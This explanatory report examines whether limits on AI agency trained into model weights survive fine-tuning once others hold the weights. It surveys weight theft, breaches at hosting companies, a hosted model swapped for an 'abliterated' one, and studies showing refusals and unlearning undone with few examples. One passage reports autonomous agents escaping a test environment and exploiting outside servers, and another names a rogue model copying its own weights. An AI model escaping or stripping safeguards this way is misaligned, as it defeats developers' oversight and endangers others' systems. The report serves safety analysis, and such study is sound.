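# Do limits on AI agency built in by training survive once others hold the weights?

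## What does it mean to limit an AI model's agency by training?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps. It plans, calls software tools, reads the results and continues with little direction from a person. Most of today's agents run on large language models, and a model's agentic capability is its ability to work this way. To limit it, a developer can train the model to decline autonomous work, train away its skill with tools, or never teach that skill. Each of these is a trained restriction, a limit in the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) rather than in the software around it.

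Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. They may have downloaded an open-weight model (one whose weights are public), stolen a closed one, or agreed to host a model for its developer. Trained restrictions attract interest because every copy of the weights includes them. How long they last depends on how much effort it takes to remove them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make them harder to remove. Most of the evidence they survey concerns refusals and hazardous knowledge, and agency has been studied much less.

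### How a model gets its weights

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Pretraining sets the model's weights by running it over enormous amounts of text and correcting its predictions. Leading models have more than a trillion weights and learn from tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of efficient training methods by the AI company Thinking Machines.

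The corrections come in small moves, the optimiser steps. At each step the training software draws a batch of examples, computes a loss L that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. In the simplest version

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the move. Researchers often report how many steps it took to remove a restriction, and that figure means little without the batch size. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, one step took in 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. The whole run had only 10,400 steps, but those steps covered about 5.3 million attempts.

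Post-training is the further training a developer does after pretraining, with far less data and narrower aims, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, decline certain requests and use tools. Some of it is supervised, in which case the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. This suits long tasks because checking a result is often easier than writing out every correct step.

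Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples or tasks, and a holder can do it with the same methods as the developer. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. It needs memory for the slopes and running averages as well as for the weights themselves, so it usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the model does. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is much lighter. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small add-on:

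W′ = W + γBA.

Here B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a constant. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it has almost 17 million entries, while the thinnest possible B and A have 8,192 between them. Training such an adapter requires only slightly more hardware than running the model.

Thinking Machines found that training adapters works as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but less well once the data exceed the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, even the smallest adapters matched full fine-tuning. The company's explanation is that each attempt yields roughly one bit of information, success or failure. A run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each therefore yields about 320,000 bits, while the smallest adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million adjustable numbers. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in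 *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different internal structure. Equal scores on a task therefore do not show that both methods changed the model in the same way, and one method may still remove a restriction that survives the other.

### From predicting text to taking actions

A pretrained model is not yet an agent. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) notes that a language model is not trained to act in any environment or to reach any goal beyond predicting the next word. It also argues that predicting human writing well requires some inference about the writer's beliefs and aims, so a text predictor can serve as a building block for systems that act. Developers have since trained models directly to act. *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) describes training on pairs of queries and responses, which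 puts the ability to use tools into the weights.

The rest of the agent is a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Companies often call all or part of this a "harness". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one request, until the model returns a final answer.

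The model only produces text, and the scaffold carries out every action on a computer. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, concludes from this that the same model can behave very differently depending on its prompts, tools, memory and loop. A poor score on an agentic test may therefore reflect a poor scaffold, and anyone who holds the weights is free to build a better one.

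### Disposition, skill and permissions

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of agency from computer science and draws four dimensions from them: autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (how far the system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. These dimensions work well for comparing a chatbot with a self-driving car. Dividing agency by where a limit on it would be placed is more useful for finding out what someone with the weights can undo.

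A model's disposition is its tendency to act without being asked, or to continue when it could stop and check. Its skill is its ability to carry out a long task, which includes choosing a sensible next step, writing a valid tool call and recovering from an error. Both are in the weights. The rest of the model's agency comes from its scaffold and permissions, which determine what tools exist, what they are allowed to access and whose approval they need.

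Developers already train disposition. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the company places its Claude models in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause rather than assume. Anthropic reports, as a sign of the effect, that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. This is direct evidence about agency, but it cannot show how much the training contributed because it compares tasks, not models with and without the training.

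The scaffold around a model can stop a coding assistant from running commands. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a user can write a rule that denies the command-line tool, and the scaffold then leaves that tool out of everything the model receives. A narrower rule keeps the tool but blocks particular commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, such rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". OpenAI describes two layers of this kind in Codex: a sandbox fixes what the assistant can technically do, and an approval policy fixes when it must ask. In the read-only setting, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run anything. A developer could also aim for the same outward result by training, as the lower half of this table shows.

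| What stops the command | Where the limit sits | What a holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold offers no command tool | Scaffold | Use a scaffold that offers one |
| The operating system blocks the action, or a person must approve it | Computer and settings | Run the model elsewhere, with other settings |
| The model declines, or always asks first | Weights (disposition) | Change the weights, or find a prompt that gets round the habit |
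| The model cannot write a working tool call | Weights (skill) | Change the weights |

An ordinary user might see no difference among these arrangements, since in every case the command does not run. The difference matters to someone who holds the weights, because a copy of them does not include the deny rule, the sandbox or the approval policy. It also does not include a monitor for suspicious activity or a rate limit on customer requests, which run on the developer's servers. The holder can run the model without these controls and has no need to defeat them. Casper and colleagues call filters and similar external tools trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model, even where the developer ships them with the weights.

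### Four restrictions that live in the weights

The most familiar method is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests that it is able to fulfil. Applied to agency, it would produce a model that answers questions about a task but will not carry the task out alone, or that stops for permission at every step. The ability to act alone is suppressed, meaning that it is still encoded in the weights but not shown. An absent ability is one that the model never learned or has lost.

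Unlearning aims deeper: it is training meant to remove a particular ability or body of knowledge from a finished model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the usual recipe as the minimisation of a weighted sum,

J = λ₁·L(forget) + λ₂·L(retain) + γ·Ω.

Minimising the forget term lowers performance on the target, the retain term preserves performance on everything else, and Ω penalises moving far from the original weights. When the target is a set of training records, the exact standard of success is a model statistically indistinguishable from one trained without them. This standard can't be applied to a skill, because nobody can list the records it came from. Cheng and Amiri, who introduced the unlearning of tool use as a research problem, therefore treat it as removing knowledge rather than forgetting individual samples. They were motivated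 by insecure tools, privacy rules and tools that go out of service, not by limiting autonomy.

A training method's name does not establish what it achieves. Xu and colleagues distinguish behavioural suppression, which blocks an output but may leave its source recoverable, from real removal, and they note that changing the weights does not by itself show that removal succeeded. The distinction can blur, as in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026), which starts from models that had unlearned certain answers but found them again by using tools, without any fine-tuning. The paper proposes adding a round of reinforcement learning in simulated tool environments, which penalises using tools to find the forbidden answers and rewards normal tool use elsewhere. Although the result is called unlearning, the model keeps its skill with tools and acquires a trained disposition not to use it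 for those answers.

A model can also lose tool use through narrow specialisation. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines a theorem-proving model that lost it by accident through heavy training on formal mathematics. A developer might do the same on purpose and release a specialist. Such a model appears to lack the skill, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the skill is absent or suppressed.

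The remaining option is never to teach the skill. A developer can filter the relevant material out of the pretraining data, or leave tool use and long tasks out of post-training. Proposals for AI that is non-agentic by design go further in the same direction. Filtering has an obvious target when the aim is to remove a topic such as dangerous biology, but agency is more diffuse. If Andreas is right that models pick up a usable understanding of goals and plans from ordinary human writing, no filter that leaves ordinary writing in place will prevent this. In practice, "never taught" will then mean that the model wasn't trained to act on that understanding.

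### Durability as a restoration cost

Enough training undoes any of these limits, so how well they last has to be expressed as a number. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a restriction withstands deliberate changes to the weights or internal activity. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines one version of it precisely as the "hitting time", the smallest number of optimiser steps after which the model's expected loss on the attacker's data falls to a chosen threshold. A guarantee against a whole family of attacks has to hold against the fastest one.

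For agency a broader measure is more useful, the restoration cost: the least data, computing, money and skill that brings a restricted ability back to a stated level. Let R be the restricted model, U the same model without the restriction, A a score on agentic tasks and G a score for general ability. The restoration cost is then the smallest budget b that buys an altered model M with

A(M) ≥ t·A(U) and G(M) ≥ (1 − d)·G(R).

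The share t sets how much of the unrestricted model's agentic ability must return, and d sets how much of the restricted model's general ability may be lost in the process. Suppose the unrestricted model completes 60 of 100 multi-step tasks and the restricted one completes 5, and that the restricted model scores 70 on a general test. With t = 0.9 and d = 0.1, the restored model must complete at least 54 tasks and score at least 63 on the general test. All three models must run in equally good scaffolds, or the comparison will reflect differences in the software rather than in the models. If the developer never taught the skill, the unrestricted model U may not exist, and a similar model that did learn the skill must be used instead.

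The limit d prevents an attack from counting as successful if it leaves the model too damaged to be useful. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on refusals, counts an attack as successful only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, drops by no more than 10%. Without that condition, its search for the most harmful model found some that complied with dangerous requests but were too damaged to help much. An agentic test that requires finished work partly guards against this on its own, since a badly damaged model will not finish. A test that checks only whether tool calls have the right form does not, because someone who holds the weights could train a model to produce that form and score well, even if the model could no longer reason about the task.

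A single general test may also miss damage to other abilities. Hossain and colleagues report that when MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding fell as far in 79 to 89% of cases. This suggests that most models excluded by the limit have lost other abilities too, but it does not show how often a model that passes on MMLU-Pro has also lost them.

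The budget b has several parts, and one can be large while another is small. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computing and effort among the measures in use, and note that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether obtaining suitable training data is a serious obstacle. The budget should also include preparation before fine-tuning. In experiments on hazardous biological knowledge, Rosati and colleagues rescaled part of a model's weights in a single pass, with no training and no data, and this changed how quickly later fine-tuning brought the knowledge back.

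The theorem-proving model shows that undoing a restriction can require considerable skill even when it takes little data. A hundred worked examples of tool use were enough to revive the ability, but no available model could write them. General-purpose models called tools properly, but their proofs almost never passed the checker, while the specialist wrote good proofs and ignored the tools. Chung and colleagues therefore took the tool-using part of each example from a general-purpose model and had the specialist finish the proof. Starting from some 250,000 problems, they kept about 18,000 examples that passed their checks, then picked the best hundred. They trained the model on that set 128 times over, using 32 high-end processors. Some of this effort was needed because they wanted good proofs as well as tool use, and a holder of the weights who wanted only tool use might manage with simpler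 examples.

If an experiment of this kind restores an ability for $500, the cost is at most $500, and somebody may soon find a cheaper way. If it fails, the result covers only the methods and budget the team tried. The cost can also fall abruptly once one holder has succeeded, because altered weights are as easy to copy as the originals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Someone who downloads a restored model doesn't need the data, computing or skill that it took to restore it.

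## How do outsiders come to hold the weights, and does theft differ from open release?

A developer may publish a model's weights, an intruder or employee may steal them, or criminals may break into a company that hosts them for others. Fine-tuning works the same way on a stolen copy as on a downloaded one, so the route doesn't change what a holder could in principle undo. It does affect who holds the weights, how many holders there are, and what other data and software they have. These factors determine whether the difficulty of undoing the limits will stop anyone. Theft tends to give a model to a few holders, who are probably well funded. Open release makes it available to everyone, including well-funded groups, and lets each holder share whatever they restore.

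### Open release

In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, a model with 552 billion weights. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, the company posted the files on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, modify and run them. But even at four bits per weight, the files take up 276 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold, so most people who want to run or retrain the model will have to rent processors. Many others use it through a hosting company.

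People who hold an open model get a lot of help running it. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide for users of the model-serving program vLLM, gives the number format of each part of the model and describes how each token passes through 6 of 384 specialised sub-networks, plus one that all tokens share. Someone who stole only the files of an unpublished model would have to work out such details or steal the code too.

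DeepSeek released the weights of an earlier model, V4-Flash, but not the details of its new fine-tuning, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash Outshines Pro, The Biggest GitHub Crawl Yet*. A downloader who wants to restore a missing ability may therefore have to make or find suitable examples, which was the hard part of restoring tool use in the theorem-proving model.

Nobody can recall weights once they have been openly released. DeepSeek published updated weights for V4.1-Flash on 17 October, and the vLLM guide recommends them but still lists the September version. If a developer discovers that a restriction is weak, it can publish a version with a stronger one, but people who prefer the old version will keep it.

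### Theft from a developer

The usual reference on stolen weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at RAND, an American research organisation. It describes how thieves might get at a leading model and what it would take to stop them, with the aim of giving developers and policymakers a common vocabulary. Weights are an obvious target because a thief gets the results of a developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing without paying for them.

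The team identified 38 distinct attack methods. These fall into nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, including running unauthorised code through a known but unrepaired flaw and using compromised credentials. The team then estimated which attackers could carry out each attack. These attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page from Irregular, the security company whose chief executive was a co-author.

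This work produced five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL1 can keep out amateurs, one at SL3 can withstand organised cybercriminals and disloyal insiders, and one at SL5 can withstand a state that has made the theft a priority. The scale measures only the protection around the weights, so a developer's level does not depend on what restrictions it has trained into the model.

The security levels developers have reached are not public, according to a speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights from the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker guessed that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. The aim has since moved higher. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a task force that is trying to turn SL5 into a standard companies can adopt, while security teams at AI labs try to improve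 protection without slowing development.

If the speaker's guess is about right, most leading labs could keep out ordinary criminals but not a determined state. Security screens out weaker attackers, so the better it gets, the more capable a successful thief is likely to be. Anyone who can steal weights from a lab at SL4 can almost certainly afford the processors and engineers needed for fine-tuning. A trained restriction that costs $50,000 to undo would add very little to the difficulty of their operation.

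A thief may also get more than the weights. Hogan Lovells notes that the attacks in the RAND study can reach the training data as well. An insider may know how the developer built the model and which of its restrictions are weak. An intruder might find a version saved before the developer trained the restriction in, if it is stored on the same systems as the finished model, and would then have no restriction to undo. This shortcut fails only for an ability that the developer never taught the model. A developer that relies on a trained restriction to limit the harm from theft therefore has to guard its unrestricted versions at least as carefully as the model it deploys.

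The intruder can also be an AI system. In July 2026 autonomous agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of a secure test environment and got into Hugging Face's servers, and Fortune (2026) confirmed that they had also exploited a flaw in code that a customer was running at the cloud company Modal Labs. *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists a rogue system copying out its own weights among the dangers that better security should prevent. A trained limit on agency might help against this danger, though not against human thieves, because it could make the model less able to carry out the break-in. The limit would have to work only until someone altered the weights, which is easier than surviving the changes a holder can make.

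It is hard to say how often weights have been stolen. A state that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep it secret, and the victim might not know. Most publicly known cases are ones that somebody noticed, so they are a poor guide to how often thieves succeed or what they do with the weights afterwards.

### Break-ins at hosting companies

Many companies run open-weight models, or their own adaptations of them, on somebody else's computers. One host, Fireworks AI, has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it found that an outsider was using its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company said in its first bulletin that keys and tokens stored by some customers had been accessed, but that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data.

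Five weeks later, on 9 November, Fireworks announced that the October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (quoted in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). It also disclosed a second breach, on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines. One person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some of them with customer data.

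The usefulness of incomplete weights depends on which part the thief has. Half the layers of an otherwise unpublished model would be nearly worthless on their own. But many customers of such companies adapt open-weight models, and an adapter of the kind described earlier is a small file that works with a public model, so a thief who had only the adapter could download the rest. Fireworks has not said publicly which of these its customers lost. The incident therefore shows that parts of models can leak from a host, but not whether anyone now has a working copy of a private model.

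The intruders seem to have been ordinary criminals. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators attributed the early October breach to a well-known, financially motivated group. David adds that the company linked the activity to the resale of stolen access to language models. People in that trade want working models and paying customers, and they may have no interest in fine-tuning, though they could do it cheaply. The intruder on 24 October ran an unauthorised workload on Fireworks' machines, and someone who steals computing time does not pay for the computing that fine-tuning requires. Where customers' datasets are stolen along with parts of their models, the thief may not have to gather training data either.

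The timeline also shows that a victim can be slow to learn what was taken. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), a notice from a software company that used the host, reports that Fireworks contacted the company on 2 November about a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion deleted all its data stored with Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November it learned that the intruders might have reached customer data too. Deleting files and revoking credentials prevents further losses but does not affect copies already taken. Uber, another customer, reported that its alerts never fired, because the attacker had used the host's valid credentials.

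An intruder at a host can also change the model that customers are using. Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to open models, disclosed such a case on 19 November in its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026). The company said an unauthorised party had replaced its copy of V4.1-Flash with an "abliterated" one, meaning one altered to reduce or remove refusals. The swap lasted from 01:24 UTC on 8 November to 06:35 UTC on 10 November, a little over 53 hours.

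Prime Intellect then tested the substitute on three sets of harmful requests. The differences were stark.

| Test | Requests | Refused by the original | Refused by the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

The company measured ability with GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, and τ-bench, which tests whether a model can use tools and follow rules during a task. Neither score changed, so a customer who had checked the service with either test would have noticed nothing wrong.

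This incident is evidence about refusals, and it bears on agency only in that the alteration left the model's skill with tools intact. DeepSeek promotes V4.1-Flash for agent tasks and had no reason to limit its agency, so the incident cannot show whether a trained limit on agency could be removed as cleanly. The attacker needed to know little about fine-tuning, because the altered weights were already public and only had to be downloaded and put in place. That required access to the servers, and the attacker had administrative access, according to an email from the routing service OpenRouter quoted in Faisal (2026), *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*. Prime Intellect has not disclosed how the attacker got that access or how many requests the substitute model answered.

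### Altered models in circulation

The weights used in that attack belong to a large and growing stock. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". The "heretic" tag comes from Heretic, a program that removes refusals automatically and, according to WYSU (2026), has become more popular since February. Puresource News reports that NCITE, an American counterterrorism research centre, puts the number of abliterated models at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. The two counts may not cover the same labels.

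Neither figure counts distinct, working models. Uploaders choose their own tags, the same altered model can appear several times in different sizes and formats, and a tag does not prove that the alteration succeeded. One uploader, Audnai, claims that an altered version of GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model, still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Usage figures are even vaguer. The security company Alice, which has a commercial interest in the problem, puts recent downloads of such models in the millions.

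Hugging Face does remove some of these models. In early October it took down another of Audnai's versions of GLM-5.3, this one marketed for offensive hacking. The site's rules forbid models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, but a model with its refusals removed isn't necessarily designed for either, and thousands of them remain. Taking a page down makes a model harder to find, but people who already have copies keep them and can post the model elsewhere.

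Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it matters that these models are easy to download, even if a determined criminal could make one anyway. He distinguishes removing safeguards for yourself from distributing the result to everyone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, replies that the alteration merely makes a model answer what people ask, and that this does not mean they will misuse it. Both can be right, since most downloaders may be harmless, and the few who are not still save themselves the work of removing the safeguards.

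What outsiders can do with such a model depends on the skill it had from the start. Stokel-Walker cites tests in which Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in separate tests once its restrictions were gone. Its developer had limited the model's willingness to comply with harmful requests but left the skill in the weights. The same is true of nearly all the altered models in these counts, which limits what the counts can show about agency. A count of models that developers had trained to be poor agents and others had then repaired would be much more informative, but hardly anybody releases such models.

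### One state or thousands of downloaders?

The table compares the routes for an ordinary copy of the weights. Encrypting the weights or tying them to particular hardware could change some entries.

| | Likely holder | What comes with the weights | Number of holders | Chance of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Hobbyists, researchers, companies, states | Guides and code for running the model, often without the training recipe | No limit | None |
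| Theft from the developer | A state, a capable criminal group or an insider | Whatever else the thief can reach, possibly training data and unrestricted versions | One group, unless it sells or publishes them | Very small |
| Break-in at a host | Criminals looking for something to sell | Customers' secrets and datasets, perhaps only part of a model | One group, unless it sells or publishes them | Very small |

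Suppose that restoring agentic capability to a restricted model costs $200,000, mostly for processors. Almost no hobbyist will pay that, but a state that has already spent millions of dollars stealing the model will hardly notice the expense. The restriction would therefore succeed if hobbyists were the only concern, but it would fail against such a state.

The main difficulty might instead be getting the data and know-how. A thief may lack the developer's training tasks, scoring rules for reinforcement learning or scaffold, and it cannot ask the public for help with a model it is not supposed to have. This is the best argument that a trained restriction would slow down a state. But a state can hire people to write training tasks, use open-weight models to generate examples of tool use, and build a scaffold from published ones. If the theft included the developer's data, the handicap mostly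 disappears. The delay might be weeks or many months, and there is no public case of a stolen frontier model from which to measure it.

Downloaders have smaller budgets, but there are a great many of them. If each of N holders has an independent probability p of restoring the ability and publishing the result, the probability that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 5,000 people hold the weights and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, P is more than 99%. For a single thief with an even chance, it is 50%. The formula treats holders' chances as independent, which is too pessimistic when no known method works on a restriction, because all 5,000 will then fail together. But holders also try different methods and read about each other's attempts, and only one has to succeed, since everyone else can download the result.

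A restriction on an openly released model therefore has to withstand the most capable holder who is willing to share. If the model is stolen, the restriction has to withstand the thief, who may be more capable than any hobbyist but is also more likely to keep the restored model private. Theft does less damage in that respect, until the thief sells the weights or posts them online, which makes the model as public as any open release. Open release has no corresponding advantage, because states can download the weights too, which exposes the restriction to both states and hobbyists at once.

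The comparison also depends on which other models are available. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most of the known frontier models from China are fully open-weight. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that open-weight models were getting almost as good as frontier ones. A state or criminal group that wants a capable agent can start with one of these open-weight models instead of the restricted one, since nobody has trained them to be less agentic. Undoing a restriction is worth the trouble only if the model would then be clearly better than the best unrestricted model anyone can download.

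## How little fine-tuning undoes refusals and unlearning?

Undoing refusals and unlearning usually takes little fine-tuning. Researchers have removed most of a model's refusals with ten training examples. In several models, a single optimiser step restored much of the hazardous biology knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Skills that researchers deliberately hid have returned after one worked example. None of these experiments limited a model's ability to act as an agent, so they bear on agency only by analogy, and the analogy is closer for some kinds of limit than for others.

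### Refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, ran an experiment that much of the later work cites. They used two models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. One was Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion weights. The other was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through a paid service. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, going through the set five times. They then gave the models 330 new harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade every response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses with the worst grade.

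| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 cost less than $0.20. On Llama, it took five optimiser steps, because all ten examples fitted into one batch. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train the safeguards.

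OpenAI could inspect the data its customers uploaded, but its checks flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. Fine-tuning on just ten examples with nothing harmful in them also raised the rate of harmful responses, from zero to 87.3% on GPT-3.5 and to 72.1% on Llama. Mixing 100 examples of safe behaviour into the 100 harmful ones reduced the rate on GPT-3.5 from 91.8% to 23.0%. A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can require such a mixture, but someone who holds the weights chooses the data and can leave the safe examples out.

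Qi and colleagues also found that people can weaken safeguards unintentionally. Fine-tuning for one pass on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% on GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% on Llama. (The starting figures differ slightly from the table's because the system prompts were different.) Dolly, a similar dataset, did somewhat less damage. Larger weight updates and smaller batches generally increased the damage, and safeguards against malware and fraud requests weakened more than most others. If a trained habit of stopping for approval is equally fragile, a company could weaken it just by fine-tuning the model on its own paperwork.

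Developers have had three years to improve on these models, but the weakness persists. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 16 models, including open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and closed Gemini and GPT models, on 1,000 examples with harmless content, built for the purpose. The models' safety scores fell consistently and by a lot. Accidental damage persists too. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that models often refuse far fewer harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning for a specialist field, and proposes restoring the refusals by editing the weights directly. That could help a well-meaning company, but a holder who wants the refusals gone has no reason to use it.

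Most published experiments use models far smaller than today's largest. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights in July 2026, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). That is 400 times the size of the Llama model above. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, an analysis by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, removing refusals from models of frontier size is uncertain and can often degrade their performance. The altered DeepSeek model that intruders planted at Prime Intellect is a counterexample, since it is also very large and lost its refusals with no measured loss of ability. But this is one model on two tests, and the people who altered it may have discarded many worse attempts. Both the Center's warning and the DeepSeek case also concern abliteration, which need not involve fine-tuning. A larger model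 needs more processors for each optimiser step, but it is much less clear whether it also needs more examples.

### Recovering knowledge or teaching it again?

Refusal training clearly leaves the underlying ability in place, but it is harder to tell whether unlearning has removed knowledge. If an unlearned model answers questions about dangerous biology after fine-tuning, the knowledge may have remained in the weights, or the fine-tuning may have taught it again. The difference matters to an attacker, because someone who has to supply the knowledge gets little from the model.

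Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only makes them harder to access. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model gets better at the remaining fifth, those facts must still have been in its weights, and the retraining only made them accessible again.

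To check this reasoning, they invented random birthdays and retrained a model on four fifths of them. The model had never seen any of the birthdays before, and its best score on the rest was 31.2%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. So retraining on some of the birthdays taught the model almost nothing about the others.

The main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. Deeb and Roger measured success by a recovery rate,

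R = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining,

with both accuracies taken on the facts left out of the retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, R was at least 88% for each of the three unlearning methods they tried. One of these was RMU, a leading method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it reads hazardous text and tries to leave the rest alone.

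The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success, because a model that has forgotten everything still scores 25% by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would then mean a score of about 53%, which is roughly four fifths of the original's advantage over guessing and so still most of the knowledge. Retraining also brought back most of the dates when the researchers applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy on the material they wanted to keep fell to 25%.

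The result was different for the invented birthdays, which a model can learn only by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned the model on them and then applied unlearning. RMU failed again, but the recovery rate was below 35% with the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than those made by pretraining.

A further experiment makes it more likely that those two methods had erased most of the birthdays. The researchers taught a model a set of birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers (the successive stages through which it processes text), then applied unlearning only to the second half. The birthdays therefore had to remain in the weights. Retraining raised accuracy from 35% to 83%, so the test can detect fine-tuned facts that survive unlearning. But this evidence comes from a single dataset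 of made-up facts, which have few connections to anything else the model has learned.

Far less data is often enough. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared unlearning with refusal training on the same hazardous topics, using Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned small adapters on ten passages from the "retain" data, which unlearning is supposed to leave intact and which does not contain the hazardous knowledge. The scores below are for the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The researchers took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal could not hide hazardous knowledge.

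| Restriction | Score with the restriction | Score after fine-tuning on ten unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | n/a |
| RMU (unlearning) | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO (unlearning) | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% |

General ability fell by less than two percentage points. Fine-tuning on the ten passages restored about 92% of the score lost to RMU, 80% of that lost to refusal training and 66% of that lost to NPO. RMU did worse than refusal training, so on this evidence the label "unlearning" is a poor guide to how well a method will last. Fine-tuning on 1,000 passages completely undid all three restrictions. The team also brought RMU's score back to 64.7% without fine-tuning. They did this by altering the model's internal activity as it ran, which could not have taught it any biology.

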